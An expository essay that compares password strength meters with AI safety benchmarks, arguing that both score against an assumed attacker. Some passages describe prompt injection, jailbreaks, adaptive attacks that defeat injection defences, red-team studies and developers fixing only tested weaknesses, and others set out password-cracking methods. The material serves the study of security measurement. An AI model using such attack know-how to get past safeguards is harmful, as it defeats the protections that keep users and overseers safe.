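# Safety scores that assume a fixed attacker: evidence from password meters and AI leaderboards

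## What it means for a score to assume an attacker

A safety score is a grade or number for how well something resists attack or misuse. Many websites show one for the password a user is choosing, and several organisations publish them for AI models. Nobody can try every attack, so the people who build a score pick some attacks, or simulate one kind of attacker, and report how well the password or model resisted. Their result holds for the attacks they tried, but it may not hold for the ones criminals will try.

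Password meters, which rate a password's strength as the user types it, are a simple example of scoring that assumes an attacker. In *From Very Weak to Very Strong*, de Carné de Carnavalet and Mannan (2014) ran nearly four million passwords through the meters of 11 large web services. Yahoo!'s meter rated "Password1" very strong, and Dropbox's rated it very weak. According to the paper, meters usually either give higher scores for length and a mixture of character types or check for weak patterns such as common words. Scoring by length and mixture makes sense against a thief who tries combinations of characters blindly, but real thieves tend to begin with passwords that have worked before. *Strength of Passwords*, guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives "Password1!" as an example of what they are likely to guess.

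In prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in material that an AI assistant reads, such as an email. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested two defences that present the assistant's input in a way meant to keep the assistant on the user's task. When the attacks came from a standard benchmark's fixed set, as few as 1% succeeded. The researchers then used a search program that kept revising its attacks, and more than 95% succeeded against each defence.

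### The attacker behind the score

Testers compute a safety score against an assumed attacker, whose method, knowledge and budget they decide beforehand. Sometimes they state these assumptions, and sometimes they only imply them through what they choose to check.

What follows is mainly about the attacker's method. In a static attack, testers choose the attacks in advance, usually as a list of known attack texts, and do not revise them based on the target's responses. An adaptive attacker changes method after seeing the defence or its responses. Attackers also differ in what they know. Someone attacking an AI model may see its internal parameters, only the probabilities it assigns to possible outputs, or only the text it returns.

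The attacker's budget is easiest to see with passwords. *Helping Users Create Better Passwords* (Ur, Kelley, Komanduri and colleagues, 2012) begins with two attackers. One types guesses into a login page that locks after a few failures, so all but the most obvious passwords survive. The other has stolen the site's password database and can test guesses offline, at a rate that NIST puts at many billions per second. A password can be safe from the first attacker and nearly worthless against the second. To measure offline resistance, Ur and colleagues simulated a cracking program and counted the guesses it would make before reaching each password. This count, called the password's guess number, depends on the cracking method as much as on the password.

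The usual attack on an AI model is the jailbreak, an input built to get past the refusal training, filters and monitors that stop a system from giving harmful help. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) class it as a direct prompting attack, as distinct from an injection hidden in someone else's document. Testers commonly report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests, or of attack attempts, that a judge counts as successes. The judge may be a person, a simple rule or another AI model. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that this rate has a clear meaning only if testers specify what counts as success, which harmful goals the attacker may have, and under what conditions the attacker works.

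Some AI scores assume no attacker. Testers give the model harmful requests directly and count the refusals. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) treats this baseline as separate from resistance to jailbreaks, since a model can do well on one and badly on the other.

A difference between the two fields limits how far lessons from passwords apply to language models. Cracking passwords is mostly a search problem, so a program can simulate the thief fairly well. Nasr and colleagues wrote in 2025 that attacks on language models still depended heavily on human ingenuity, which is harder to simulate. Automation has since caught up somewhat. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), an attacking model working without a human expert found failures in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days.

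### Measured score and real security

Let S(x, A) be the measured score of a thing x against an assumed attacker A, where higher means safer. If A's attacks on an AI model succeed 30% of the time, S is 70%. Let R(x) be the real security of x, on the same scale. R doesn't depend on A because it is defined as resistance to the attackers who actually exist.

The attacker A in S(x, A) is easy to leave out, but without it a score can be misread. A month after that red-team study, the research group FAR.AI reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that Claude Fable 5 had withstood every attack FAR.AI's testers tried. The two findings are compatible because the testers used different attacks and looked for different harms.

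No one observes R directly, so researchers estimate it by testing stronger or more realistic attackers, or by studying stolen passwords. They also disagree about what to estimate. Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate as an estimate of the average probability of success over a stated range of attack goals. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence is only as good as its performance against the strongest possible attacker. An average suits a company that expects to lose some accounts out of millions. Performance against the strongest attacker is a better measure when a single success could do great damage, as with help in making a biological weapon.

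S can misrepresent R in two ways. The first is a starting gap, a difference between S and R on the day the testers first compute S. The assumed attacker may be weaker than the real ones, the sample of harmful requests may be unrepresentative, or the judge may be counting the wrong thing. Chouldechova and colleagues give the deliberately silly example of a test that counts a response as harmful if it contains the word "hibiscus", a definition that is exact but unrelated to safety. A starting gap can also make a system look worse than it is. In one published set of "harmful" requests, they found a question asking for tips on using adult dating apps, which a model could answer without breaking its provider's rules on any reasonable reading.

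Publication can then widen the gap. Once people see the score, they change the password or the model from x to some new version x′. The score gain is S(x′, A) − S(x, A), and the security gain is R(x′) − R(x). It follows that

S(x′, A) − R(x′) = [S(x, A) − R(x)] + [score gain − security gain].

The left side is the gap after people have reacted. The first bracket is the starting gap, and the second is whatever the reaction has added. A test can therefore be accurate when it is released and misleading a year later, even if the test itself hasn't changed. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction by scoring an AI benchmark's correctness separately from its longevity, which suffers when, for example, developers train their models on the test material.

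If publication does push the score up, security may rise with it, stay where it was, or fall.

Testing before release can close off many routes of attack, as Vassilev and colleagues note, and so make a successful attack take more effort than many attackers will spend. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), speaking for the UK AI Security Institute, reported that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. The institute's testers still broke every system they tried. Seven hours is a small obstacle to a determined group, though a real one to a casual misuser.

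**Only the score rises.** The prompt-injection defences described above come close to this. They stopped nearly all of the benchmark's fixed attacks, yet Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference in which types of attack worked with and without such defences. The problem was milder in Ur and colleagues' password experiments, where people who saw a meter chose longer passwords, but these were only marginally harder to crack unless the meter scored strictly.

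A score can rise while security falls. When a meter demands complexity, people may choose passwords they can't remember. NIST warns that they are then more likely to write them down or store them unsafely, and some of those methods allow attacks that the meter doesn't account for. Similarly, an AI developer could move staff from an untested weakness to a tested one.

### A worked example

Suppose that ten types of attack exist and a published test covers four of them. An AI system resists two of those four, so its score is 50%. It also resists three of the six types outside the test. If all ten types count equally, its real security is also 50%, so there is no gap at the start between its score and its real security.

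The developer now fixes the two failures found in the test, and the score rises from 50% to 100%. The system resists seven of the ten attack types, up from five, and the other three still work. The score has risen by 50 percentage points, while the share of attack types it resists has risen by 20.

The count of ten assumes that every attacker picks one type at random, tries it and stops, but most attackers can try again. The table gives the chance that the system withstands every attempt when an attacker tries several different types. Its last column describes an attacker who has read what the test covers, guesses that the developer has dealt with those four types, and goes straight to the other six.

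| Attack types tried | Before the fixes, choosing blindly from ten | After the fixes, choosing blindly from ten | After the fixes, skipping the four tested types |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| 2 | 22% | 47% | 20% |
| 3 | 8% | 29% | 5% |
| 4 | 2% | 17% | 0% |

The fixes help against the blind attacker in every row, although that attacker still breaks into a system with a perfect score five times in six by the fourth attempt. They don't help against the attacker who has read the test, because the same three weaknesses remain among the same six types. That attacker does slightly better than a blind attacker did before the fixes, because the published test shows which types to skip. An attacker who tries all ten types gets in every time, both before and after the fixes.

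Real attacks differ in difficulty and in how many people know them, and a good fix may stop attacks that nobody had tested. If the developer's two repairs had also closed one of the three untested holes, the security gain would have been 30 points. If the three remaining attacks each took weeks of expert work, most attackers would give up, and a count of holes would understate what the developer had achieved.

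### Goodhart's law with an opponent

This problem is an instance of Goodhart's law. In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart, writing on monetary policy, observed that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse" once people use it to control something. The best-known version comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) trace both wordings in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* and then ask when the law is true.

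They model a measure M as the true goal G plus a discrepancy ξ, so M = G + ξ. In the terms used above, M is the score, G is real security and ξ is the gap. They look only at the candidates with the highest M. When the discrepancies follow a bell curve, M stays informative near the top and loses its value very slowly. When very large discrepancies are more common than that, many of the top candidates may be there because of their errors. They estimate that even with a correlation of 0.9 between measure and goal, which most people would call excellent, selecting more narrowly than about the top half can be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. They call the law weak when pushing the measure higher does nothing for the goal, and strong when it does harm, which matches the two bad results of publication.

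Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extend the model to discrepancies that depend on the goal, and add a benign case in which the measure stops being informative while the goal keeps improving. They also acknowledge that their model is limited because it includes no malicious actor. The discrepancy is drawn from a probability distribution, so a large one occurs by chance.

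Ordinary teaching to the test involves one party who reacts to the measure, but a safety score also involves an attacker. A pupil who studies only the four chapters on the exam will know too little about the other six, but will on average cope with a fair share of the problems that turn up in later life, because those problems aren't chosen to target the missing chapters. An attacker looks for gaps and needs only one. The developer chooses repairs with the score in mind, and the attacker then chooses attacks based on what the repairs left open. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020), following a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, lists gaming by adversaries as its own kind of Goodhart failure, separate from imperfect correlation and from the breakdown of a relationship at extreme values.

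Computer security has long assumed that attackers can choose how to attack. Nasr and colleagues point out that cryptographers define a system as secure only if it resists every attacker within a stated limit on computing power. No password meter or jailbreak test can guarantee that, so people who use their scores must rely on evidence about what happens after publication. In the worked example, two fifths of the score gain was a security gain against an attacker with one blind attempt, but none of it was against an attacker who had read the test. How much of a score gain is a security gain for the meters and AI tests that people actually use?

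## How password meters turn an assumed cracker into a score

How far a password meter's ratings are from real password strength when it is released depends largely on the attacker its designers assumed. Later designers assumed an attacker who had studied millions of stolen passwords, and their meters often rate passwords very differently from the early ones.

### Counting length and character types

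The simplest meters count characters. *No Single Silver Bullet* (Wang, Shan and colleagues, 2023) describes two of them. Microsoft's meter rates a password very weak if it has fewer than 8 characters, weak if it has 8 to 14, and strong if it has 15 or more, or perfect if those 15 or more include at least two types of character. The meter on 12306, China's railway ticketing site, gives its highest rating to passwords with capital and small letters, digits and an underscore. Under these rules, Microsoft's meter would rate "Password1!" weak and "passwordpassword1" perfect, while the railway's would rate "Password1!" medium and "Password_1" strong.

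Such rules assume a brute-force attacker, who guesses blindly. If each of l characters can take b values, there are b^l strings to try. For ten characters drawn from the 94 printable ones on a keyboard, that is about 5.4 × 10^19. *Measuring Real-World Accuracies and Biases in Modeling Password Guessability* (Ur, Segreti and colleagues, 2015) reports running a cracking program at about 10 billion guesses a second on a machine with six graphics cards. At that speed a full search would take about 170 years, and each further character would multiply the time by 94.

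Counting works fairly well against brute force. Wang and colleagues compared twelve meters on passwords from six sites, and Microsoft's was among the three most accurate against brute force on four of them. Against an attacker who guesses the likeliest passwords first, the same meter ranked second from last on all six. But brute force is rare. Ur and colleagues note that it is so inefficient that crackers use it only on very short passwords or computer-generated random ones.

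### The NIST entropy estimate

In the 2000s NIST tried to allow for the way people actually choose passwords. NIST's *Electronic Authentication Guideline* (2006) measures strength in bits of entropy, where a password with k bits is supposed to be as hard to guess as one drawn at random from 2^k possibilities. For random passwords this is just the brute-force count in another form, H = log₂(b^l). For passwords that people choose, NIST started from the work of Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who had asked people to guess the next letter in a piece of English text. They found the first letter hard and later ones easier. NIST turned this into a scoring scheme:

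- 4 bits for the first character
- 2 bits for each character from the second to the eighth
- 1.5 bits for each from the ninth to the twentieth, and 1 bit for each after that
- 6 bits more if the site requires both capital letters and non-alphabetic characters
- up to 6 bits more if the site rejects passwords that appear in a large dictionary

"Password1!" has ten characters, so it scores 4 + (7 × 2) + (2 × 1.5) = 21 bits. A site's composition rule adds 6 bits, for a total of 27. The password can't get the dictionary bonus, because the kind of check NIST described would reject a simple variation on a single word. NIST suggested that a site could grade individual passwords this way, and gave 24 bits as an example of a minimum. A site with that minimum and the composition rule, but no dictionary check, would have accepted "Password1!".

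Twenty-seven bits corresponds to about 134 million equally likely passwords, but a real cracker would probably guess "Password1!" much sooner than that suggests. Ur and colleagues ran John the Ripper, a popular cracking program, against passwords from a policy that required all four types of character, and it guessed the similar password "P@ssw0rd!" on try 801. That password has nine characters and scores 25.5 bits, or about 47 million possibilities, so the estimate was too high by a factor of roughly 59,000. The count of 801 excludes guesses that broke the policy, so it describes an attacker who knew the site's rules. "Password1!" is no more original, so it would probably be guessed about as early on a site that allowed it.

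NIST assumed an attacker who knows only a user's name and has to guess through the login page. The guideline required this attacker's chance of success over the life of a password to be no more than 1 in 1,024 at Level 1 and 1 in 16,384 at Level 2. A site could use the bits to calculate how many wrong guesses it could safely permit. For a 25.5-bit password at Level 2, the limit is 2^11.5, or about 2,900 guesses, over three times as many as John the Ripper needed.

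In the guideline, NIST called it "a big assumption" that passwords resemble English text, described the scheme as a very rough rule of thumb, and said it lacked data on the passwords people choose under particular rules. It predicted that people would meet a composition rule in the easiest way, with a capital at the start and a symbol at the end, but it still gave the rule 6 bits, which multiplies the implied number of guesses by 64.

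#### The test on leaked passwords

The missing data became available when an attacker broke into RockYou, which made applications for social networks, and posted more than 32 million of its users' passwords online. In *Testing Metrics for Password Creation Policies* (2010), Weir, Aggarwal and colleagues ranked five million of these passwords by popularity and used the ranking as a list of guesses against a separate million. They then tested what share could be guessed within the number of attempts that NIST's method allowed. At Level 1, the share should have been no more than 0.097%.

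| Minimum length | NIST estimate | Guesses allowed at Level 1 | Share cracked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 16 bits | 64 | 3.21% |
| 8 | 18 bits | 256 | 6.04% |
| 9 | 19.5 bits | 724 | 7.19% |
| 10 | 21 bits | 2,048 | 7.12% |

The attacker opened 33 to 74 times as many accounts as the standard permitted. Raising the minimum length, up to nine characters, made the result worse, because the formula gave so much credit for each extra character that it allowed the attacker many more guesses. The excess was proportionally larger at Level 2, where a minimum of seven characters allowed only four guesses, but those four opened nearly 1% of accounts, about 160 times the permitted share.

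These policies had no list of banned passwords, although NIST called for one at Level 2. Weir and colleagues therefore repeated the attack with the 50,000 most common passwords banned. The attacker's success rate at Level 1 fell sharply to 0.85%, but this was still almost nine times the limit.

The estimate also made some passwords look weaker than they were. Sixteen bits implies that every password of seven or more characters should be cracked within 65,536 guesses, but 50,000 guesses cracked only a little over a quarter of them. A single number can be wrong in both directions. Suppose half of a site's users choose "123456" and the other half each pick at random from 2^40 possibilities. This mixture has exactly 21 bits of entropy, the figure NIST gives for a ten-character password without any checks. Twenty-one bits suggests about two million guesses, yet the first guess cracks half the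 accounts, and most of the others would survive hundreds of billions. Adjusting the points for each character can't fix this, because entropy is an average and an attacker starts with the easiest passwords.

The test has limits. RockYou didn't enforce a single policy, so Weir and colleagues had to sort its passwords by length afterwards, and people who choose a long password freely may be more careful than people who have to. That would make the results for long passwords look better than they should. RockYou accounts were also of little value to most of their owners, but the same list of guesses did better against passwords from most of the other sites tested than against RockYou's. NIST itself now says entropy is challenging to estimate for passwords that people choose, and relies mainly on length.

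### Looking for familiar patterns

The Dropbox meter that rated "Password1" very weak is zxcvbn, named after a row of keys that some people use as a password. Wheeler (2012) introduced it in *zxcvbn*, a post on Dropbox's technical blog, which cautioned that a meter matters less than limiting login attempts and storing passwords securely. The program assumes an attacker who knows the usual tricks. It splits a password into recognisable pieces, estimates how many guesses each would take, and combines the estimates. In "Password1!" it can recognise one of the most common passwords, with a capital letter and a short ending, so the first eight characters add very little to the estimate.

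The program's estimate of how many guesses a password would take depends on which parts of the password it can recognise. According to npm's *zxcvbn* page, it recognises 10,000 common passwords, common American names, common English words, dates, keyboard patterns, reversed words and the usual swaps of symbols for letters. It then converts the estimate into a score from 0, for a password that would be guessed within a thousand tries, to 4, for one that would survive 10 billion.

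A later paper, Wheeler's *zxcvbn* (2016), reports that 1.5 megabytes of word lists are enough to match the best-known guessing attacks up to 100,000 guesses, and that 29 kilobytes are enough up to 1,000. That range covers an attacker guessing at the login page. The top two scores deserve less confidence because they begin far beyond it, at 100 million and 10 billion guesses. Zulip, a team chat program, sets its minimum within that range, at 10,000 guesses. Its documentation page *Password strength* says this gives significant protection against online attacks, and that nearly half of users, left to themselves, choose passwords that wouldn't survive a million guesses.

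An attacker who speaks another language can easily not match the one zxcvbn assumes. "woaini1314", which means roughly "I love you forever" in Chinese, was the 18th most popular password on Dodonew, a Chinese shopping site. The standard version of zxcvbn estimated that cracking it would take about 85 million guesses. When Wang and colleagues replaced some of zxcvbn's English word lists with Chinese ones, the estimate dropped to 63 guesses.

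### Guess numbers from models of real passwords

Pattern matching relies on a programmer to think of the patterns, but researchers have also built models that learn them from stolen passwords. These models assign a probability to every possible password, and the simulated attacker tries passwords in order from most to least probable. A password's guess number is its place in that order.

One such model is the probabilistic context-free grammar, which learns templates and the pieces that fill them. It treats "monkey99" as six letters followed by two digits. Suppose 5% of its training passwords have this form, one in a thousand of the six-letter pieces is "monkey", and one in fifty of the two-digit pieces is "99". The model then gives "monkey99" a probability of 0.05 × 0.001 × 0.02, or one in a million. The method is weak on passwords that mix character types inside a word. It splits "P@ssw0rd"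 into "P", "@", "ssw", "0" and "rd", so it fails to detect the word.

A Markov model predicts each character of a password from the few before it, typically five. Neural networks do the same, but more flexibly. *Fast, Lean, and Accurate* (Melicher, Ur and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the password "bad". Its probability is the chance of starting with "b", times the chance of "a" after "b", times the chance of "d" after "ba", times the chance that the password ends there. The paper's network uses up to ten preceding characters for each prediction.

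Finding a guess number by listing every more probable password is slow. Melicher and colleagues estimated that listing 10 billion would take their network about 16 days. They used a shortcut that Dell'Amico and Filippone had published in 2015. Draw n passwords at random from the model, and let p_i be the probability of the i-th. For a password with probability p,

guess number ≈ the sum of 1/(n × p_i) over all drawn passwords with p_i > p.

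A password of probability p_i appears about n × p_i times in the sample, so this weighting makes each password count about once. With a million or more draws, the margin of error was usually below 10%.

In general, the network guessed more passwords than the older methods, particularly after the first 10 billion guesses. One experiment shows how much a guess number depends on the attacker's training. Only 2.6 million of the 105 million passwords in the larger training set had 16 characters or more, so the network had few long examples to learn from. The researchers first trained it on everything and then retrained its upper layers on long passwords alone. After 10^15 guesses, it had cracked 22% of the long test passwords, compared with 15% of the same passwords without the retraining.

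Melicher and colleagues also compressed a smaller network to a few hundred kilobytes so it could run inside a web page and respond in a fraction of a second. They designed this meter to err toward underestimating password strength. It ignores capital letters when it computes a guess number, then applies a safety factor that lowers the estimate further. Some users will get a worse rating than their password deserves, but fewer will trust a weak password.

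### Four cracking methods and a hired firm

A guess number from any of these models is still a simulation. Ur and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the 2012 meter experiments, were the first to check such simulations against professional crackers. Their main test used 13,345 passwords that people had created for research under four policies, because professionals would already know most leaked passwords. They repeated part of the analysis on 30,000 leaked passwords and got about the same results.

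The team ran four automated methods: a grammar, a Markov model, and two similar programs called John the Ripper and Hashcat. The two programs start from a list of words and known passwords and apply rules to each entry, such as adding a digit or replacing a letter with a symbol. All four methods learned from the same 19.4 million words and leaked passwords, and their attacks were static. The researchers also hired KoreLogic, a firm that recovers passwords for large companies and runs a well-known cracking contest. KoreLogic's attacks were adaptive because an analyst wrote special rules before each one and added more after 10 trillion guesses, based on the passwords already cracked.

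| Policy | Passwords | Cracked by automated methods | Cracked by KoreLogic within 100 trillion guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 8 characters | 3,062 | 60–70% for each method except Markov, after a trillion guesses | Not attempted |
| At least 8 characters, all four types, no common words | 3,000 | About 30% each for John the Ripper and Hashcat; over 40% for all methods together | 44% |
| At least 16 characters | 2,054 | 10% for John the Ripper, 16% for the grammar, over 20% for Hashcat | 33% |
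| At least 12 characters, three types | 990 | About 20% for Hashcat | 33% |

The automated methods had already shown the first group to be insecure, so KoreLogic did not attack it. The Markov model was so slow that it stopped long before the others. To find out where KoreLogic's advantage came from, the researchers limited what it could use in a separate trial on the remaining 4,239 passwords. The firm's private rules helped much more than its private word lists, and the rules its analyst wrote during the attack brought another large gain.

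On the passwords of 12 or more characters, all four automated methods were ahead of KoreLogic until after 10 trillion guesses, when the analyst's new rules produced a sudden jump in its results. For an attacker limited to relatively few guesses, the simulations were a reasonable substitute for an expert and sometimes cracked more passwords.

The cracking programs gave reasonable results only because the researchers had configured them carefully. On the passwords with all four character types, Hashcat's default rules cracked about 2%, while an experienced user's rules cracked 30%. Changing John the Ripper's rules raised its share from under 3% to 29%. Many earlier studies had used default settings, so they assumed an attacker much weaker than a competent criminal with the same program.

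#### Large groups and single passwords

Ur and colleagues found that any of the cracking methods, if well configured, would give broadly the same answer about which of the four policies produces the strongest passwords. Each method fails to crack some passwords that another cracks, but many of these differences cancel out across thousands of passwords. Some differences remain, however. After a billion guesses at the passwords with all four character types, the grammar had cracked 20%, while Hashcat and John the Ripper had each cracked less than 3%.

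For a single password, differences between the two methods can't cancel out. Of the passwords guessed by John the Ripper or the grammar, 51% had guess numbers that differed by more than a factor of ten, and a few differed by a factor of more than a trillion. John the Ripper's 801st guess was "P@ssw0rd!", which the grammar never guessed, for the reason given above. The grammar reached "Abc@1993" after 48,670 guesses, and John the Ripper never reached it. A meter based on only one of the methods would have rated one of these very weak passwords as excellent.

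Whether a second character type made passwords harder to crack depended on the cracking method, but a meter that counts types awards points for it regardless. Among passwords created under the most basic policy, the Markov model cracked 63% of those with one type and 52% of those with two, while John the Ripper's success rate barely changed. The grammar cracked 78% of those with one type and 86% of those with two.

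Ur and colleagues therefore advise running several methods and scoring each password x by the smallest G_m(x), where G_m(x) is its guess number under method m. They advise this because a real attacker can run several methods too. An attacker who alternated between four of them would reach the password within four times the smallest guess number, a small difference when the methods can disagree by factors of thousands or millions. Up to about 10 trillion guesses, KoreLogic never did substantially better than this combined measure and often did worse. The measure can still be too high, since an attacker may have a method that the testers lack. Adding a new method, such as the neural network of the following year, can only lower the measure or leave it unchanged.

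### Why no meter is most accurate everywhere

Wang and colleagues tested twelve meters against different assumed attackers, using passwords from seven Chinese and seven English-language sites to train and test the meters. They assumed that an attacker at the login page makes at most 10,000 guesses and tries the most popular passwords first, so a good meter should rank passwords by popularity. They measured how closely each meter's ranking matched the true popularity ranking, and gave more weight to common passwords because a mistake about those affects more accounts.

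For an offline attacker, the question was whether a meter gives clearly different scores to the passwords that fall and the ones that survive. As their measure they used the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

KL(P‖Q) = the sum over all scores i of P(i) × log[P(i)/Q(i)],

where P(i) and Q(i) are the shares of the two groups that receive score i. If the meter scores both groups alike, the result is zero.

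The best meter against guessing at the login page was fuzzyPSM, a grammar that also learns how people alter their old passwords to make new ones, followed by zxcvbn. For offline guessing, the best meter depended on the method of attack. MultiPSM, which combines a list of banned passwords, a brute-force check and two Markov models, generally did best against brute force and against an attacker who used every method. A Markov meter did best against an attacker who used a Markov model, as Wang and colleagues had expected. This result should make readers cautious about any meter whose designers tested it against an attacker much like the one it assumes.

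They also name zxcvbn as the most accurate meter against dictionary attacks, in which the attacker applies rules to a list of words. In their figures, zxcvbn had the highest average across the six test sites, but it came first on only one, and four other meters led on the other five. The best meter changed from site to site even when the method of attack stayed the same.

As with cracking methods, combining meters helped. Wang and colleagues converted the scores of fuzzyPSM and MultiPSM to a similar scale and added them. The combination did better than all twelve meters in tests of guessing at the login page, and better than either fuzzyPSM or MultiPSM alone in most of the offline tests.

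All the attackers in these tests guess without knowing anything about the user. Wang and colleagues left out attacks that use personal information or a person's old passwords, partly because a website could hardly collect such data without controversy. But many people reuse passwords. Weir and colleagues cite a study of logins stolen through infected computers, in which 28% of users had the same password on more than one site. Melicher and colleagues mention 20 million accounts on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, that attackers got into because people had reused passwords. If a password has leaked from one site along with its owner's email address, an attacker can use it as the first guess on another site, even if every meter gives it a guess number in the trillions.

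## How people change their passwords when shown a meter

A password meter helps only if it gets people to choose better passwords than they otherwise would. Even an inaccurate meter can have this effect, but no meter can if people ignore it. Researchers measure the effect by randomly assigning people to see a meter or no meter and comparing the passwords they choose.

### Longer passwords and stronger ones

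In *How Does Your Password Measure Up?* (2012), Ur, Kelley and colleagues asked 2,931 people to create a password of at least eight characters. A control group saw no meter, and everyone else saw one of 14. All 14 gave points for length and for mixing character types, and most differed only in appearance. Some had a tiny or a huge bar, for example, and one had a cartoon rabbit that danced faster as the password improved. Two meters with an ordinary bar were much stricter than the standard one. One showed only half the points a password had earned, and the other showed only a third.

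Almost every meter made passwords longer. The average length was 10.4 characters in the control group, 12.0 with the standard meter, 14.9 with the half-score meter and 14.3 with the one-third-score meter. People who saw strict meters also used more digits, symbols and capital letters.

The researchers then calculated what share of the passwords a simulated cracker would guess within each of three limits on the number of guesses. The cracker was a grammar of the kind described in the previous section. The table also shows how long each limit would take to reach at 10 billion guesses a second, the speed mentioned earlier, and at 10,000 a second. Doneva, Hennig and Mayer use the slower speed in *I found the text to be encouraging* for a site that stores its passwords with a deliberately slow scrambling method.

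| Guesses | Time at 10 billion a second | Time at 10,000 a second | Cracked, no meter | Cracked, half-score meter | Cracked, one-third-score meter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 million | 0.05 seconds | 14 hours | 21.0% | 5.8% | 4.7% |
| 50 billion | 5 seconds | 58 days | 35.4% | 19.5% | 16.8% |
| 5 trillion | 8 minutes | 16 years | 46.7% | 26.3% | 27.9% |

The standard meter did much less. After five trillion guesses, the cracker had found 39.4% of the passwords chosen with it, a share not statistically significantly different from the control group's. Yet against a brute-force attacker, 1.6 extra characters would make a password about 1,400 times harder to find. The standard meter therefore clearly raised scores but improved security only slightly, if at all, probably because many people lengthened their passwords in ways the cracker could predict.

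The strict meters counted the same crude features, so better measurement can't explain why they worked. They seem to have kept people trying for longer. According to Ur and colleagues, people who saw lenient meters tried to fill the bar and disliked choosing a password labeled "bad" or "poor", goals that a lenient meter lets them reach early. People who saw strict meters spent longer on their passwords and were more likely to change them while typing, though they also found the meters more annoying.

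Stricter scoring helped only up to a point. People who saw the one-third-score meter cared less about satisfying it, and their passwords were no stronger overall than those chosen with the half-score meter. The most likely explanation is that the target seemed too hard to reach. Someone whose careful, 14-character password still earns a low rating may conclude that the meter is unreasonable, or that a good rating isn't worth the trouble. In Route Fifty's *Those meters that rate password strength work, until they don't* (2013), Lujo Bauer, one of the researchers, advised against pushing users too far.

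### Accounts that matter and accounts that don't

The people in that experiment were choosing passwords for a study. *Does My Password Go up to Eleven?* (Egelman, Sotirakopoulos and colleagues, 2013) reports a laboratory experiment and a field experiment designed to show what people do when they don't know that anyone is studying their passwords.

According to Threatpost, a security news site, the 47 participants in the laboratory experiment were from the University of British Columbia and believed they were testing how easy its web portal was to use. When they logged in, they saw a notice that their password had expired and that they had to choose a new one for their real university account. Some saw no meter, some saw an ordinary bar running from weak to strong, and some saw a meter that compared their password with those of other users. Both meters led to significantly stronger passwords.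 Two weeks later, according to Big Think, the people who had seen a meter had no more trouble remembering their passwords than the others.

In the field experiment, 541 people created a password for an account that didn't matter to them. The meters made no observable difference. Many people reused weak passwords from similar accounts, and only 13% remembered seeing a meter. Egelman and colleagues concluded that the site's unimportance had outweighed any effect of the meters.

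The value of the account is a plausible explanation, but the two experiments also differed in the task. The laboratory participants had to replace an existing password, while the field participants were registering on a new site, where reusing an old password is easiest. A meter might do little even for a new bank account if the customer already has a password in mind. The two experiments can't separate these explanations.

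The laboratory result also depends on how the researchers measured strength. They used zero-order entropy, the brute-force count from the previous section, which rises whenever someone adds a character or a symbol, and people who saw a meter did both. The experiment is good evidence that a meter can change a real password on an account that matters, but we can learn little from it about how much harder those passwords were to crack. In *Influencing user password choice through peer pressure*, a 2011 thesis on laboratory studies with the same university's login system, Sotirakopoulos also measured entropy and found that it was higher with either kind of meter than with none.

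Egelman didn't think people were wrong to ignore a meter on a trivial account. He argued in Network Computing's *How Password Strength Meters Can Improve Security* that people have limited memory and shouldn't waste it on low-value accounts, and that websites should do more to prevent offline attacks. His argument is weaker if the same password also protects a valuable account.

#### Later tests with small or no effects

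In *Lessons Learned from Evaluating Eight Password Nudges in the Wild*, Renaud, Zimmermann and colleagues (2017) tested password prompts on a university website where students looked up coursework dates and grades. The tests covered 497 students in one academic year and 776 in the next. In the first year, two groups saw a graph of other students' passwords, with an arrow that moved along it as they typed to show zxcvbn's estimate of their password's strength. The researchers found no effect of this or any other prompt on password length or strength.

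The researchers warned against concluding that there was no effect. They had measured strength only by zxcvbn's score from 0 to 4, and under the thresholds they used, a password could become almost a hundred times harder to guess without moving up a level. But they also recorded exact length, which other experiments had found easy to change, and found no effect on it either.

Amador, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Prospects for Improving Password Selection*, had people create an account on an experimental news site. Anyone who chose a weak or moderate password then had to say whether they wanted to go back and choose a stronger one. In the second of two studies, with 607 participants, one group got this question without first seeing a meter, and the meter made no significant difference. The wording of the answers mattered more. About a quarter of people improved their password when the button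 for keeping it said they would be ignoring possible financial loss and identity theft. People may find a question they have to answer harder to overlook than a coloured bar.

The trial by Doneva and colleagues compared six meter designs with a plain password box. On average, people chose longer and stronger passwords with each of the six meters than with the plain box, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The study had only 89 people in seven groups, about 13 in each, so it could have detected only a very large effect.

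### Telling people what is wrong with a password

Most of these meters showed people little more than that a password was weak. *Design and Evaluation of a Data-Driven Password Meter* (Ur, Alfieri and colleagues, 2017) describes one that also shows why. It combines a neural network like those in the previous section with 21 checks for habits such as common words, keyboard patterns and digits at the end. The bar reflects the lower of the two guess numbers. Beside it, the meter gives up to three pieces of advice about the user's password. Users who choose to display their password also get more specific advice and a suggested improvement, such as "My123passwoRzd" in place of "Mypassword123".

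The researchers tested versions of this meter on 4,509 people in two experiments. Some participants had a lax policy, which required at least eight characters and banned the most common passwords. Others needed at least 12 characters of three types. Within each policy, the feedback ranged from none to a bar alone to the full meter, and the strictness of the bar varied.

Under the lax policy, people created stronger passwords when they saw the bar alone, and stronger ones still when the text was added. The full meter raised the median length from 10 characters to 12 and, by the researchers' estimate, made passwords 44% stronger than those created without feedback.

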